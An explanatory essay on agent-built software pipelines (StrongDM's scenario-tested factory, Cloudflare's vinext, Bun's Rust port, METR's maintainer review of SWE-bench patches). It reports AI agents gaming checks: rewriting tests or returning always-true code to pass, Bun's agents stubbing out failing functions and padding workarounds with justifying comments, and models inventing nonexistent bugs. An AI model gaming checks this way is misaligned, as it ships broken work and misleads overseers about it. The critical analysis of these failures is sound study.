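The agents didn't get very far until the team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that always returns "true". Suppose a function decides whether an employee may open a database, and the only test uses an employee who is allowed to open it. A function that always returns "true" passes this test, but it also lets every other employee open the database.

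The team considered broader tests, but an agent can rewrite any test stored in the codebase to match its code, or write code that does only what the test checks. So the team switched to scenarios, end-to-end user stories that it often kept outside the codebase. In an invented example, a new employee joins the finance team, gets access to its documents, then moves to another team and loses that access. A language model judges whether the running software did what the user needed.

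StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. People provide a starting point, which can be a full spec, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase.
2. Agents write the code.
3. The software runs through the scenarios in conditions as close as possible to real use.
4. The results go back to the agents, which revise the code.
5. The loop ends when the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

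Since the starting point can be a few sentences, people have to exert much of their control through the scenarios, so it matters who writes them. A caption in McCarthy's essay mentions an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models write at least some of them and people select and adjust them. If so, a scenario can contain the same misreading as the code unless a person notices it.

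McCarthy compares hidden scenarios to a holdout set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to test whether a model has learned something general. The comparison isn't exact, because researchers shouldn't use holdout results to guide training, while the agents here keep revising until the scenarios pass. The agents can't see the scenarios to copy the answers, but feedback on each failure can gradually reveal what the scenarios check. To address this, a team could keep a second set of scenarios and run it only once, before release, though McCarthy doesn't mention one.

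### Clones of Okta and Slack

The team's software works with other companies' services, such as Okta, which manages employee logins, and Slack, a workplace chat service. These services limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat heavy automated activity as abuse. So the team built clones of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets that imitate how each service responds to other programs.

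Agents wrote the clones. As Willison (2026) understood it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the team gave an agent a service's full public documentation and had it build an imitation as a self-contained program, optionally with a simplified user interface. Taylor added that he used popular client libraries, the ready-made code that developers use to connect to a service, to test compatibility. If a library written for the real Okta also works with the clone, the clone correctly imitates at least the features that the library uses. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compares each clone with the live service until it stops finding differences.

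The clones let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying for access to the real services. The team can also create failures that would be dangerous in a live service, and repeat a scenario under identical conditions. In the Slack clone that Willison saw, simulated employees introduced themselves before requesting access to other simulated systems.

However, a wrong clone gives wrong test results, as one commenter pointed out in *Software factories and the agentic moment* (2026), a discussion of McCarthy's essay on the forum Hacker News. In the refund example, a clone of the card company's service might process one request at a time while the real one accepts two at once, so the double refund would never appear in testing. A former StrongDM customer predicted constant breakage as the real services changed. StrongDM's comparisons partly answer this objection, but they reveal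 only the differences that someone thinks to look for, and the team would have to repeat them whenever a service changed.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has since released an emulator of many of its services. Willison reports that a large group of agents wrote it, with 29,684 commits in the first three weeks. AWS has an advantage over StrongDM because it can inspect the services it is imitating.

### What the satisfaction score measures

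Much of the team's software contains language models itself, so it can behave differently each time it runs. The team therefore replaced a simple pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

"Probably" is there because a model makes the judgement, and the model can be wrong in either direction.

Example 1, with invented figures: 90% of runs really do satisfy the user. The judging model accepts 98% of the good runs but also 60% of the bad ones. The reported score is

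0.98 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.882 + 0.060 = 0.942

The team would see 94.2% when the truth is 90%. With this judge, even software that never worked would score 60%:

| True satisfaction | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 79.0% |
| 90% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 96.1% |
| 100% | 98.0% |

If the team knew how often the judge made each kind of mistake, it could work out the true score from the reported one. To measure those error rates, people would have to judge a sample of runs themselves, including many bad ones. McCarthy reports neither rate.

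The feedback loop can make the problem worse. In this example, ten out of 100 runs are bad, and the judge accepts six of them. Suppose the agents fix the four that it rejects, and the judge still accepts the other six. True satisfaction rises to 94%, but the reported score rises to 0.98 × 0.94 + 0.06 = 98.1%. The judge accepts all the remaining bad runs, so running the loop for longer won't fix them.

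Example 2 assumes a perfect judge and asks what a clean record proves. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers used the software 100,000 times a day, that could mean up to 100 failures a day. With the judge from the first example, which catches 40% of bad runs, the upper limit would be 3/(0.4 × 3,000), or 0.25%, even after someone had ruled out its false alarms.

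The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 60 scenarios repeated 50 times each under identical conditions, the repeats may add almost no information. The useful n is then closer to 60, and the limit rises to 5%. Thousands of runs an hour are much more informative if the scenarios vary.

Neither calculation covers situations that no scenario describes, because both use only runs of existing scenarios. If no scenario mentions loyalty points, a million runs of the refund feature won't show whether a refund cancels the points. Suppose 5% of real use falls outside the scenarios and true satisfaction on the rest is 90%. Overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 85.5% to 90.5%, and more runs of the same scenarios can't narrow that range.

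This limit is especially serious for security software, because attackers look for odd combinations of permissions that an ordinary customer may never reach. The score also gives every run equal weight, so letting a stranger into a database lowers it no more than showing a confusing message.

### When the builder and the judge share a mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's judge may share the builder's blind spots, however varied the tests are. Jain made much the same objection to AI reviewers.

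The objection holds for some faults but not all. StrongDM's judge evaluates what the software does when it runs, which is better evidence than a second opinion on the code. If the refund page changes the balance but never sends any money, a clone of the card company's service will have no record of a payment. A judge that checks the clone's records can catch the fault even if the same model wrote the code.

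Such a judge still won't catch misread intent unless someone who knows what the manager wanted has written or checked the scenario.

The clones are another place where agents can repeat a mistake they made in the product. If agents misread Okta's documentation on suspended accounts, they could build the same error into both the product and the clone, and the two would work together without revealing it. The best protection is to compare the clone with the live service, whose behavior doesn't depend on how a model reads the documentation.

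### What $1,000 a day buys

McCarthy says a team that spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room to improve its factory. That is $20,000 per engineer over a month of 20 working days, or $60,000 for a team of three. He doesn't report what his team spent, or what the same software would have cost with human review.

Willison says the approach interests him far less at that price, because a company would need very profitable products to pay for it. A $200-a-month subscription is enough for him, though he doesn't run simulated testers around the clock. He also points out that competitors could use agents to copy a new feature within hours, which makes it harder to earn the money back.

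If a reviewer cost $100 an hour, a figure invented for this comparison, $1,000 would pay for ten hours of reading. That is enough for 10,000 lines at Thoughtworks' example rate of 500 lines in 30 minutes. The comparison is rough, and it is unfair to StrongDM because the $1,000 also pays for writing the code and running the tests. But a team that produces much less than 10,000 lines a day can't justify the spending just by saying that human review would be too expensive. It would need to show that the scenarios catch more problems, or that the agents get more done.

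One Hacker News commenter thought the spending might result from nobody reading the code. In their experience, code gets messier when nobody inspects it, and agents then use more tokens on every later change. McCarthy's account has no figures that would settle this.

### Evidence from outside the team

Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI tools, visited in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests. After three months of work, the team of three already had working demos of its coding agent, clones of half a dozen services and a swarm of simulated users. The demos showed that the factory existed, but not how many faults its software had, and the hosts chose what to show. Willison was fascinated by the hidden scenarios, but said security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code.

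The team released two projects that outsiders could examine. It published Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, as a spec with no code. It released CXDB, a system for storing agents' conversations, with about 32,200 lines of code in three languages. A commenter found that the team had squashed CXDB's history, merging the record of earlier changes, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts the code took or which bugs the agents fixed.

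According to the instructions for StrongDM's *CXDB*, the fastest way to start is with a Docker image, a packaged copy of the program. Someone soon reported that the image didn't exist. One scenario in which a new user followed the instructions would have exposed the problem.

A programmer who spent a few minutes reading parts of the CXDB server also found several places where the code ignored errors and carried on, and code that decided what to do by searching the text of its own error messages. The programmer suspected bugs but hadn't confirmed any. A member of the team welcomed the feedback, planned to have agents work on it, and conceded that human experts could still generally do better than the models.

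This was one quick look at a small part of the code, and people write code like this too. But ignored errors are an example of what scenarios can miss. Someone reading the code can see them, while a scenario reveals them only if it triggers the error and then checks what happens next.

It is also unclear how much of the software StrongDM's customers used came from the factory. A post on StrongDM's company blog attributes the method to its AI Lab, and a Hacker News reply to the former customer said the company didn't yet build its core product this way. The fact that customers relied on the core product for years is therefore not evidence that the factory works. McCarthy publishes no defect rates or incident counts for the factory's software.

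### What has happened since February 2026

Ordman (2026) announced on 5 March, in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, that Delinea, another access-security company, had bought StrongDM. Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea that uses StrongDM ID, an identity system for AI agents. StrongDM's *Products* lists StrongDM ID as a component from the factory, so at least one such component has become part of a commercial security product. The deal isn't evidence that unreviewed code is safe, because Delinea bought the whole company and may have had people review the code since.

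In May, Chauhan (2026), one of the three founding members, published *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, a guide that is more cautious than the February rules. He prefers a mixed system in which routine work proceeds automatically and risky work waits for a person. He advises teams to start with one narrow, tedious task, such as updating dependencies.

Chauhan's main example is a bug-fixing system, "The Exterminator". It decides whether a report describes a real bug and tries to reproduce it. If it can't reproduce the bug, it stops and leaves a note. If it can, an agent edits the code and repeats the failing case until the bug disappears. The system then opens a pull request with the diff, the logs and proof that the fix works. Chauhan insists that the agent must be allowed to do nothing, because current models asked to fix a bug that doesn't exist will often invent one.

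This is easier than building a new feature, where someone first has to decide what counts as working. A reproducible bug provides its own test, because whatever failed before the change should work afterwards.

Chauhan also lists ways a factory can fail. The checks may test the wrong thing, the agent may learn to satisfy them instead of the user, and a clone may gradually stop matching the real service. Pull requests may also pile up without anyone really reading them, which would bring back the problem the factory was meant to solve. He hoped to follow up about six months later with a post showing what the approach makes possible.

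Others have become more sceptical. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* reports that Dex Horthy, the chief executive of HumanLayer, drew wide attention with a series arguing that software factories can't work at scale, however good the controls around the agents are. Osmani recommends Horthy's talk on the subject in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*.

### Who is responsible for code nobody read

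The Stanford article is most concerned with what happens when such software fails. It argues that product liability, professional licensing and contracts all developed on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. It identifies three gaps:

- Liability: if an access system fails because of an error no person ever saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product.
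- Disclosure: a vendor can truthfully tell customers that agents wrote the code and that its satisfaction score was high enough, but no standard defines what score is enough.
- Contracts: vendors disclaim responsibility in the same words they used when people wrote and reviewed every line.

The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores, scenario coverage or how closely the clones match the real services. No vendor had done so when it was written. Insurers had no way to price the risk, and investors would see such a warranty as extra liability. The arithmetic above is another reason for caution, since a promise of 94% satisfaction means little to a customer who doesn't know how lenient the judge was or which situations the scenarios left out.

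The liability gap may be narrower than the article suggests. A customer buys from a company whether or not anyone there read the code, and the disclaimers limit what the customer can recover either way. The article also overstates how little people are involved. It says that no human wrote the test that validated the software, but elsewhere it describes people designing and curating the scenarios. A company could record who approved each scenario, so that a wrong one could be traced to a person.

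Chauhan's guide comes closest to a reply from the team. He writes that developers are still "on the hook for what ships", but one layer up, meaning they are responsible for the factory and therefore for what it produces. That settles who should take the blame, at least within the company.

Some vendors offer more formal answers. Yubico and Delinea want to use a hardware key to prove that a verified person authorised what an agent did. This could have helped at the fintech startup where an agent approved merges through the tech lead's account. GitLab's *Secure software factory* recommends a human owner for every system, approvals traceable to a person for risky operations, and checks that the agent making the change can't control. These measures make it easier to establish who approved a change, but that person may still not know whether the code is correct.

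The Stanford article's strongest point is that when unread software fails, nobody may know why or how to fix it. An agent can investigate, and the logs and test results that Chauhan wants with every change would help. But people who haven't read the code, and may have lost the habit of reading any, will find it harder to notice if the agent's explanation is wrong.

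## Rewriting software against an existing test suite: vinext and Bun

StrongDM's team had to think up scenarios for software that didn't exist yet. A team that rewrites an existing program can use the old program as a guide to how the new one should behave, and often has thousands of tests for it. If any team can safely accept code that no person has fully read, it is probably one doing such a rewrite. In February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare had agents rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework, in about a week. In May, the creator of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, had agents translate it into another programming language in 11 days.

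### How Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js

Next.js is a web framework, which is ready-made code that developers build websites on. Among other jobs, it matches each web address to a page, assembles pages on the server and keeps copies for reuse. Vercel, which develops Next.js, also sells hosting for sites that use it. Cloudflare, which sells hosting too, found Next.js sites awkward to run on its own platform, Workers. It wanted a replacement that would run the same website code, and named it vinext.

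Steve Faulkner, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, describes how he directed the agents. He first spent a couple of hours with Claude deciding what to build, in what order and with which abstractions. Then he repeated a short cycle:

1. Faulkner defined a task, such as adding one group of Next.js functions.
2. An agent wrote the code and tests for it.
3. The new code went through the test suite.
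4. If the tests passed, the change merged. If they failed, the agent received the errors and tried again.

After more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in tokens, vinext covered 94% of what Next.js offers to developers. It had over 1,700 unit tests, which check small parts of the code, and 380 tests that operate a site in a browser. The project took some of these tests directly from Next.js and others from OpenNext, an earlier attempt to run Next.js sites on other platforms.

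Faulkner says only that the 1,700 tests include some ported from Next.js, and his agents wrote new ones with each task. Some accounts imply that all 1,700 were ported. Their origin matters because an agent's own tests can share its mistakes, while those from Next.js reflect what its developers learned over years.

vinext had other checks besides the tests in its merge rule. One agent reviewed each pull request, and another dealt with the comments. The project also ran automatic checks for type errors and common coding mistakes, and Faulkner used a browser tool to check the pages that vinext produced. He also found pull requests in which the agent had confidently built something that didn't match Next.js.

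Nobody seems to have read vinext's code as a whole. Faulkner doesn't say how much of it he read. Techzine's *Cloudflare builds AI-driven alternative to Next.js* reports that nobody had yet reviewed the code manually at launch. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* quotes a developer who concluded from the one-week schedule that no human had gone through it.

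Faulkner thinks the project suited this method unusually well. Next.js has extensive documentation, appears throughout the models' training data and has thousands of end-to-end tests. Vite, an existing build tool, already provided much of the difficult functionality, and the models had recently become able to keep a large codebase consistent. He says the method wouldn't have worked nearly as well if any one of these had been missing. Cloudflare called vinext experimental and advised caution, although a US government site, CIO.gov, was already using it in production.

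### What outsiders found

Outsiders soon found serious security flaws. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, announced that his company had confirmed seven: two of critical severity, two high, two medium and one low.

A researcher at Hacktron, a company that sells AI security scanning, ran its agent on vinext overnight and got 45 findings. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists the 24 that the researcher then validated by hand, including four critical and seven high-severity flaws. Many of the 24 share a cause, and two are negligible.

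*How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) reports on a third search. Cubic, which sells AI code scanning, ran thousands of agents on vinext for 24 hours. The agents found hundreds of bugs and security issues, including a critical flaw that disabled login checks.

All three companies had something to gain. Hacktron and Cubic sell the kind of scan that found the flaws, and both articles end by inviting readers to get in touch or try one. Vercel competes with Cloudflare for customers. BestHub's *Vercel Uncovers 7 Vulnerabilities in Cloudflare’s New Framework* reports that Rauch published a guide to moving from Cloudflare to Vercel at the same time as the disclosure. A year earlier, according to TBPN Digest's *Vercel vs Replit vs Cloudflare* (2025), Cloudflare had responded to a critical flaw in Next.js with a tool for leaving Vercel.

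These interests are a good reason to be cautious about a count such as Cubic's "hundreds". The totals also overlap, because Vercel's team had reported some of the same bugs as Hacktron. But the main flaws were real. Hacktron demonstrated several on working sites, and Cubic supplied a patch for the one it describes.

The flaw that Hacktron's researcher considers the nastiest could send one visitor's private data to another. A web server handles many visitors' requests at once, and each request carries private data, such as proof that the visitor has logged in. Vinext was supposed to store each request's data separately, but when it couldn't find the separate store, it used one that all requests shared. Data could then leak between requests that overlapped. On Cloudflare Workers, the platform vinext was mainly for, it used the shared store for every request.

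The tests sent one request at a time, so the shared store always held the right visitor's data and every test passed. The double refund in the invented shop came from the same kind of specification gap.

The flaw Cubic reported concerns code that a site runs before it shows a page, often to check that the visitor has logged in. Next.js 16 lets developers give this code a new name. Vinext ran code with the new name while a developer was working on the site, but not in the published version. A developer could therefore test the login check, see it work, and then publish a site on which it never ran.

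Next.js has a test for what happens when the framework can't find the code it is supposed to run. The vinext team hadn't ported this test because they chose tests by feature, and other tests already covered that feature. If vinext had reported an error when it found no code it recognised, the finished site would have failed visibly instead of letting everyone in.

Sanglé-Ferrière adds that the AI couldn't have known about the new name, since Next.js 16 came out after most models' training cutoff. That can't be the whole explanation, because the development version recognised the name, so the agents had the information but applied it in only one of the two places.

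### Whether a person reading the diffs would have noticed

A reader could have found some of these flaws, but would have needed different knowledge for each:

| Flaw in vinext | Why the tests missed it | What a reader of the diff would need |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from different visitors share data | Tests sent one request at a time | Experience with simultaneous requests; the shared store is visible in the code |
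| Login check missing from the finished site | Nobody had ported the relevant Next.js test | Familiarity with the new name in Next.js 16 |
| One visitor's stored response goes to another | The rule that prevents this in Next.js isn't in its tests or documentation | The thought that a response may depend on who asks |
| Two parts of vinext interpret a web address differently, so a login check doesn't run | Each part was correct by itself | A view of several files at once |

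A reviewer would be most likely to catch the shared store, a type of bug experienced web engineers know, and least likely to catch the disagreement about web addresses. Hacktron's researcher points out that the model wrote correct code in each layer, so a reviewer who read each diff separately might find nothing wrong.

Next.js is evidence that human review doesn't stop such flaws. People wrote it and reviewed it for years, yet the critical flaw of March 2025 let attackers bypass authorisation checks, much as Cubic's did in vinext. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* list further vulnerabilities in Next.js and React, the library it is based on. Several more came to light in May 2026, but Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) says the latest release of vinext had none of them.

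The flaws in Next.js are the ones its reviewers missed, and nobody has counted the ones they caught, so these flaws don't show that reading code is useless. Hacktron's researcher says that first versions written by people are just as fragile as vinext was. A fair comparison would need a rewrite of similar size and age that people had reviewed line by line, and none seems to exist.

The agents that reviewed vinext's pull requests missed these flaws, but agents at Hacktron and Cubic found them within about a day. The shared blind spots that worry Jain may explain part of this, but the agents also had different jobs. Hacktron's agents had instructions about where attackers would probably look, and Cubic's examined the whole codebase instead of one change at a time. An AI review after the merge can evidently catch flaws that an AI review of each diff misses.

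### Vinext since the launch

Cloudflare began patching vinext after Vercel's reports. Hacktron's researcher never received an acknowledgement but saw the fixes appear on GitHub. Cubic's patch led to two more, and then to a plan to go through more than 365 directories of Next.js tests, file by file, to find what else the team had missed. That audit addresses the cause because it starts from what Next.js tests instead of from a list of vinext's features.

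*Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* notes that the first beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement. On 28 September, Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) introduced version 1.0, which it describes as production-ready and supported by an automated testing pipeline. Cloudflare's *OpenNext adapter* now advises OpenNext users to switch to vinext where compatibility allows, and the company's deployment tool uses vinext for Next.js projects by default.

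"Production-ready" is Cloudflare's own judgement. The agents built most of vinext's features in one week, but the company needed about seven more months before it would recommend the result for general use. Some of that time went into new features, so it wasn't all repair work.

### How Jarred Sumner ported Bun

Bun gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must specify when to release each piece of memory. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes. The language Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

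*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig between 3 and 14 May. Sumner too has an interest in the result, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. But he reports the faults in detail.

Sumner wanted a port, which is a translation that keeps the program's structure and behaviour, and left improvements for later. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Agents then traced and recorded how long each item of data has to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents before the translation began, so he did review a kind of plan, though it covered how to translate the code rather than what Bun should do.

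About 50 automated workflows did the rest, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at a time. They tried the method on three files before translating all 1,448, then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and finally the failing tests. In each workflow, one agent wrote a change, two or more looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewing agents worked in separate sessions and didn't see the writer's reasoning.

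These reviewers used the same model as the writers but still caught serious bugs. In one, the Rust code freed memory that another component was still using, and that component then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner shows three bugs the reviewers caught and says there were many, but he doesn't report how often two reviewers both missed one.

The agents also took shortcuts. When told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed because he was reading the workflows' output. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Changing the instructions was much quicker than correcting each file by hand.

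### What served as the reference, and what Sumner read

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and the tests run on Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both the Zig version and the Rust one. On one Linux system the suite has 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once everything passed on all six platforms.

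Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a complaint that someone had altered some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement doesn't address that complaint, because a test can be altered without being skipped or deleted.

Some tests may have needed to change. One test checked that Bun refused a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which had been too much for the Zig version. The Rust version needed less memory and could read the file, so the test failed because Bun had improved. In a project like this, any change to an old test deserves a person's review, and there should be few enough changes to read them all.

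Sumner did several kinds of review himself:

- He monitored the workflows and read their output for most of the 11 days.
- He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust, and that the agents were following the guides.
- He read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side.
- He confirmed that the tests were actually running, and tried a number of commands by hand.

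He can't have read all of it. The pull request added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 1,009 hours to read at Thoughtworks' example rate. Eleven days contain 264 hours, so even if he had read nonstop, he would have covered about a quarter of the lines.

Cost was less of an obstacle than time. Sumner estimates that the tokens cost around $165,000. At the invented rate of $100 an hour used earlier, one full reading would cost about $101,000, and ten people could finish it in two and a half working weeks. So a company that can afford such a port could probably also afford to have people read it once, if it were willing to wait. But the readers might not find much, given the kind of mistakes the port contained.

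### The faults that got through

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. The team had fixed them all. He explains four:

| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live updates broke in some projects during development | A safety check also did some necessary work, and Rust leaves that kind of check out of release builds |
| Bun crashed when reading certain text | The Zig code ignored a leftover byte, and the Rust function treated it as an error |
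| Bun crashed on some large projects | An agent left a placeholder number in the code, which cut a limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272 |
| A stray "r" appeared after package names | The Rust code processed colour markers after inserting the name, not before |

Sumner says most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. These are hard to spot by comparing the two versions side by side, because the lines match. A reviewer would need to know that one familiar-looking instruction is left out of release builds in Rust. But a reviewer who reached the placeholder number would have had a good chance of catching it, because a comment beside it described it as a stand-in until a later phase. A rule that blocks merges containing such comments might also have caught it.

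The broken live updates resemble the fault Cubic found in vinext. Both faults appeared in the version that people install or visit but not in the one that developers test with. A team that relies on tests therefore needs to run them on the finished product too.

The 19 regressions appeared before the stable release but after the Rust version was in real use. Claude Code had switched to it on 17 June, and Willison confirmed in July that the copy of Claude Code on his computer contained it. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable Rust release on 20 August. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 report 202 fixed issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 by 10 October. These totals don't separate faults introduced by the port from older ones, so the number of regressions since the stable release is unknown.

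The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one of his tests, which bundled a small project 2,000 times, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. Prisma, an outside company, also saw lower memory use when it ran a script on both versions to reproduce a known leak. The Zig version exceeded the script's 900 MiB limit after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

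The Bun team also used checks beyond the test suite. After the merge, it put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding random input to all the parsers (the parts that read files and code) around the clock. By July this had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.

However, people are reading a shrinking share of it. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, long-time user Piirainen counts 15,800 commits from one of Bun's bots in a month, compared with 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 open pull requests. He also lists the missed dates for version 1.4, which Sumner had promised for 7 July. He complains mainly about broken promises, and a late release isn't evidence of bad code. But an old test suite doesn't shorten the queue when agents open pull requests faster than anyone can decide whether to accept them.

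### When an old program can replace a spec

Both projects could check new code against something that already worked, but Bun's reference was far more complete:

| | vinext | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| What the new code had to match | The public behaviour of Next.js | The Zig version of the same program |
| Tests from the original | A selection, chosen by feature | The whole suite |
| Design of the new code | New, on top of Vite | Close to a line-by-line translation |
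| Person in charge | An engineering manager at another company | The program's creator |
| Token cost | About $1,100 | About $165,000 |
| Faults found early on | 24 validated by Hacktron, among others | 19 regressions known to Sumner |

The fault counts aren't comparable, because Hacktron was looking for security flaws in someone else's software, while Sumner lists problems his own team had recognised. Bun's port was still plausibly the safer of the two, since its agents had an original of every file to work from and had to pass every existing test.

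An old program can supply requirements that nobody thought to specify. Suppose the invented shop already has a refund feature, written in an old language, that cancels loyalty points. An agent translating the code will come across that rule. If the agent drops it, the shop can run both versions on the same orders and see that the points balances differ. The agent is also less likely to misread the intent, because its task is to do what the old program does.

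This works only if people still want what the old program does. The placeholder in Bun caused crashes partly because it exposed a small counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The reference program can also be inconsistent, in which case someone has to choose which behavior to copy. Until version 1.4.1, Bun's fetch function checked a website's identity in the same way as one part of Node.js, the older JavaScript runtime that Bun imitates. Node's own fetch function uses a different, safer check, and Bun now does the same.

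The tests also have to cover what the old program does, and they never cover everything. Next.js doesn't share a stored response between visitors when the request contains login details. According to Hacktron, this rule grew out of past incidents and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. An agent could find it in the Next.js source code, but vinext has a different design, so there was no matching line to translate. Recording real traffic and replaying it to both versions, with several visitors at once, might have revealed the difference.

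Sanglé-Ferrière concludes more broadly that AI can satisfy a known spec but hasn't been shown to build correct software without one. He points out that vinext worked where tests existed and broke where they were missing. That is partly circular, because the agent would have fixed any fault that failed a test before anyone outside saw it. His other examples support him better. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler that passed 99% of an established set of compiler tests, and the makers of the SQLite database give away their code but charge for their most thorough test suite.

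A new feature has no old version to run and no tests written after earlier failures. Someone has to decide what it should do and write the tests from that decision. *TestSuiteBench* found that agents were better at building software than at testing it. If the manager forgets to mention loyalty points when asking for partial refunds, there is no earlier refund feature to compare with the new one and reveal the omission.

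The agents had outside references for some of Bun's new features because other programs already had them. Version 1.4 of Bun passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than version 1.3 did, and version 1.4.3 added a tool that checks TypeScript code and passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. But no other program defines exactly how Bun's own functions, such as the new Bun.WebView, should behave.

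Most everyday changes keep some existing behavior and add some new behavior. When the shop adds partial refunds, its existing tests can confirm that customers can still pay and that full refunds still work, but the manager has to decide whether staff should type in a sum or tick the damaged items.

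## Patches that pass the tests, judged by people who read them

Bun's agents had to pass more than 60,000 tests, most of them written before the port. Someone approving the acceptance tests for an everyday bug fix may have only a few. Measuring what those tests miss requires experienced people to read code that has already passed them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers, who decide what gets merged, to judge agents' patches (proposed code changes) without knowing who or what had written them.

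### How the maintainers judged them

The patches were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-fixing tasks mentioned earlier. An agent gets the original bug report or request and the code from before the fix, but doesn't see the tests.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes.

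METR mixed in 47 of the human-written patches that had originally fixed the problems. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment, and 24.2 points below after it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It concludes that they would also reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

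The adjustment is rough, because dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose a share g of a model's patches deserves merging, and maintainers accept a share b of the rest. Their acceptance rate is then

m = 0.68g + b(1 − g), so g = (m − b)/(0.68 − b)

With m = 0.34 and b = 0, g is 50%, the same as METR's figure. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten (b = 0.1), g falls to 41%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81% would fit the data, which puts g between 42% and 62% when b = 0.

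The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so pytest's larger gap may be due to a strict reviewer.

### Functional faults and untidy code

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some of these faults affect what the software does, while others only make the code harder to maintain:

| Reason for rejection | What was wrong | Could a better spec have excluded it? |
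|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch had bugs or didn't solve the problem | Yes, if the spec had left out a case; no, if the agent made a coding mistake |
| Broke other code | The patch damaged something unrelated | Partly; a spec can list what must stay the same, but only tests or a reader can confirm it |
| Code quality | The code was wordy or ignored the project's standards | Yes for standards that someone can write down, hardly for clumsy code |

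Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches with faulty core functionality. On many problems where earlier models would have failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches passed and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

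A team that never reads its code may not mind untidy code, although untidiness may make later changes harder for agents too. It would mind functional faults, because those reach users. Small complaints about style don't seem to explain most of the gap. Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR recounted every patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human-written patches met that standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

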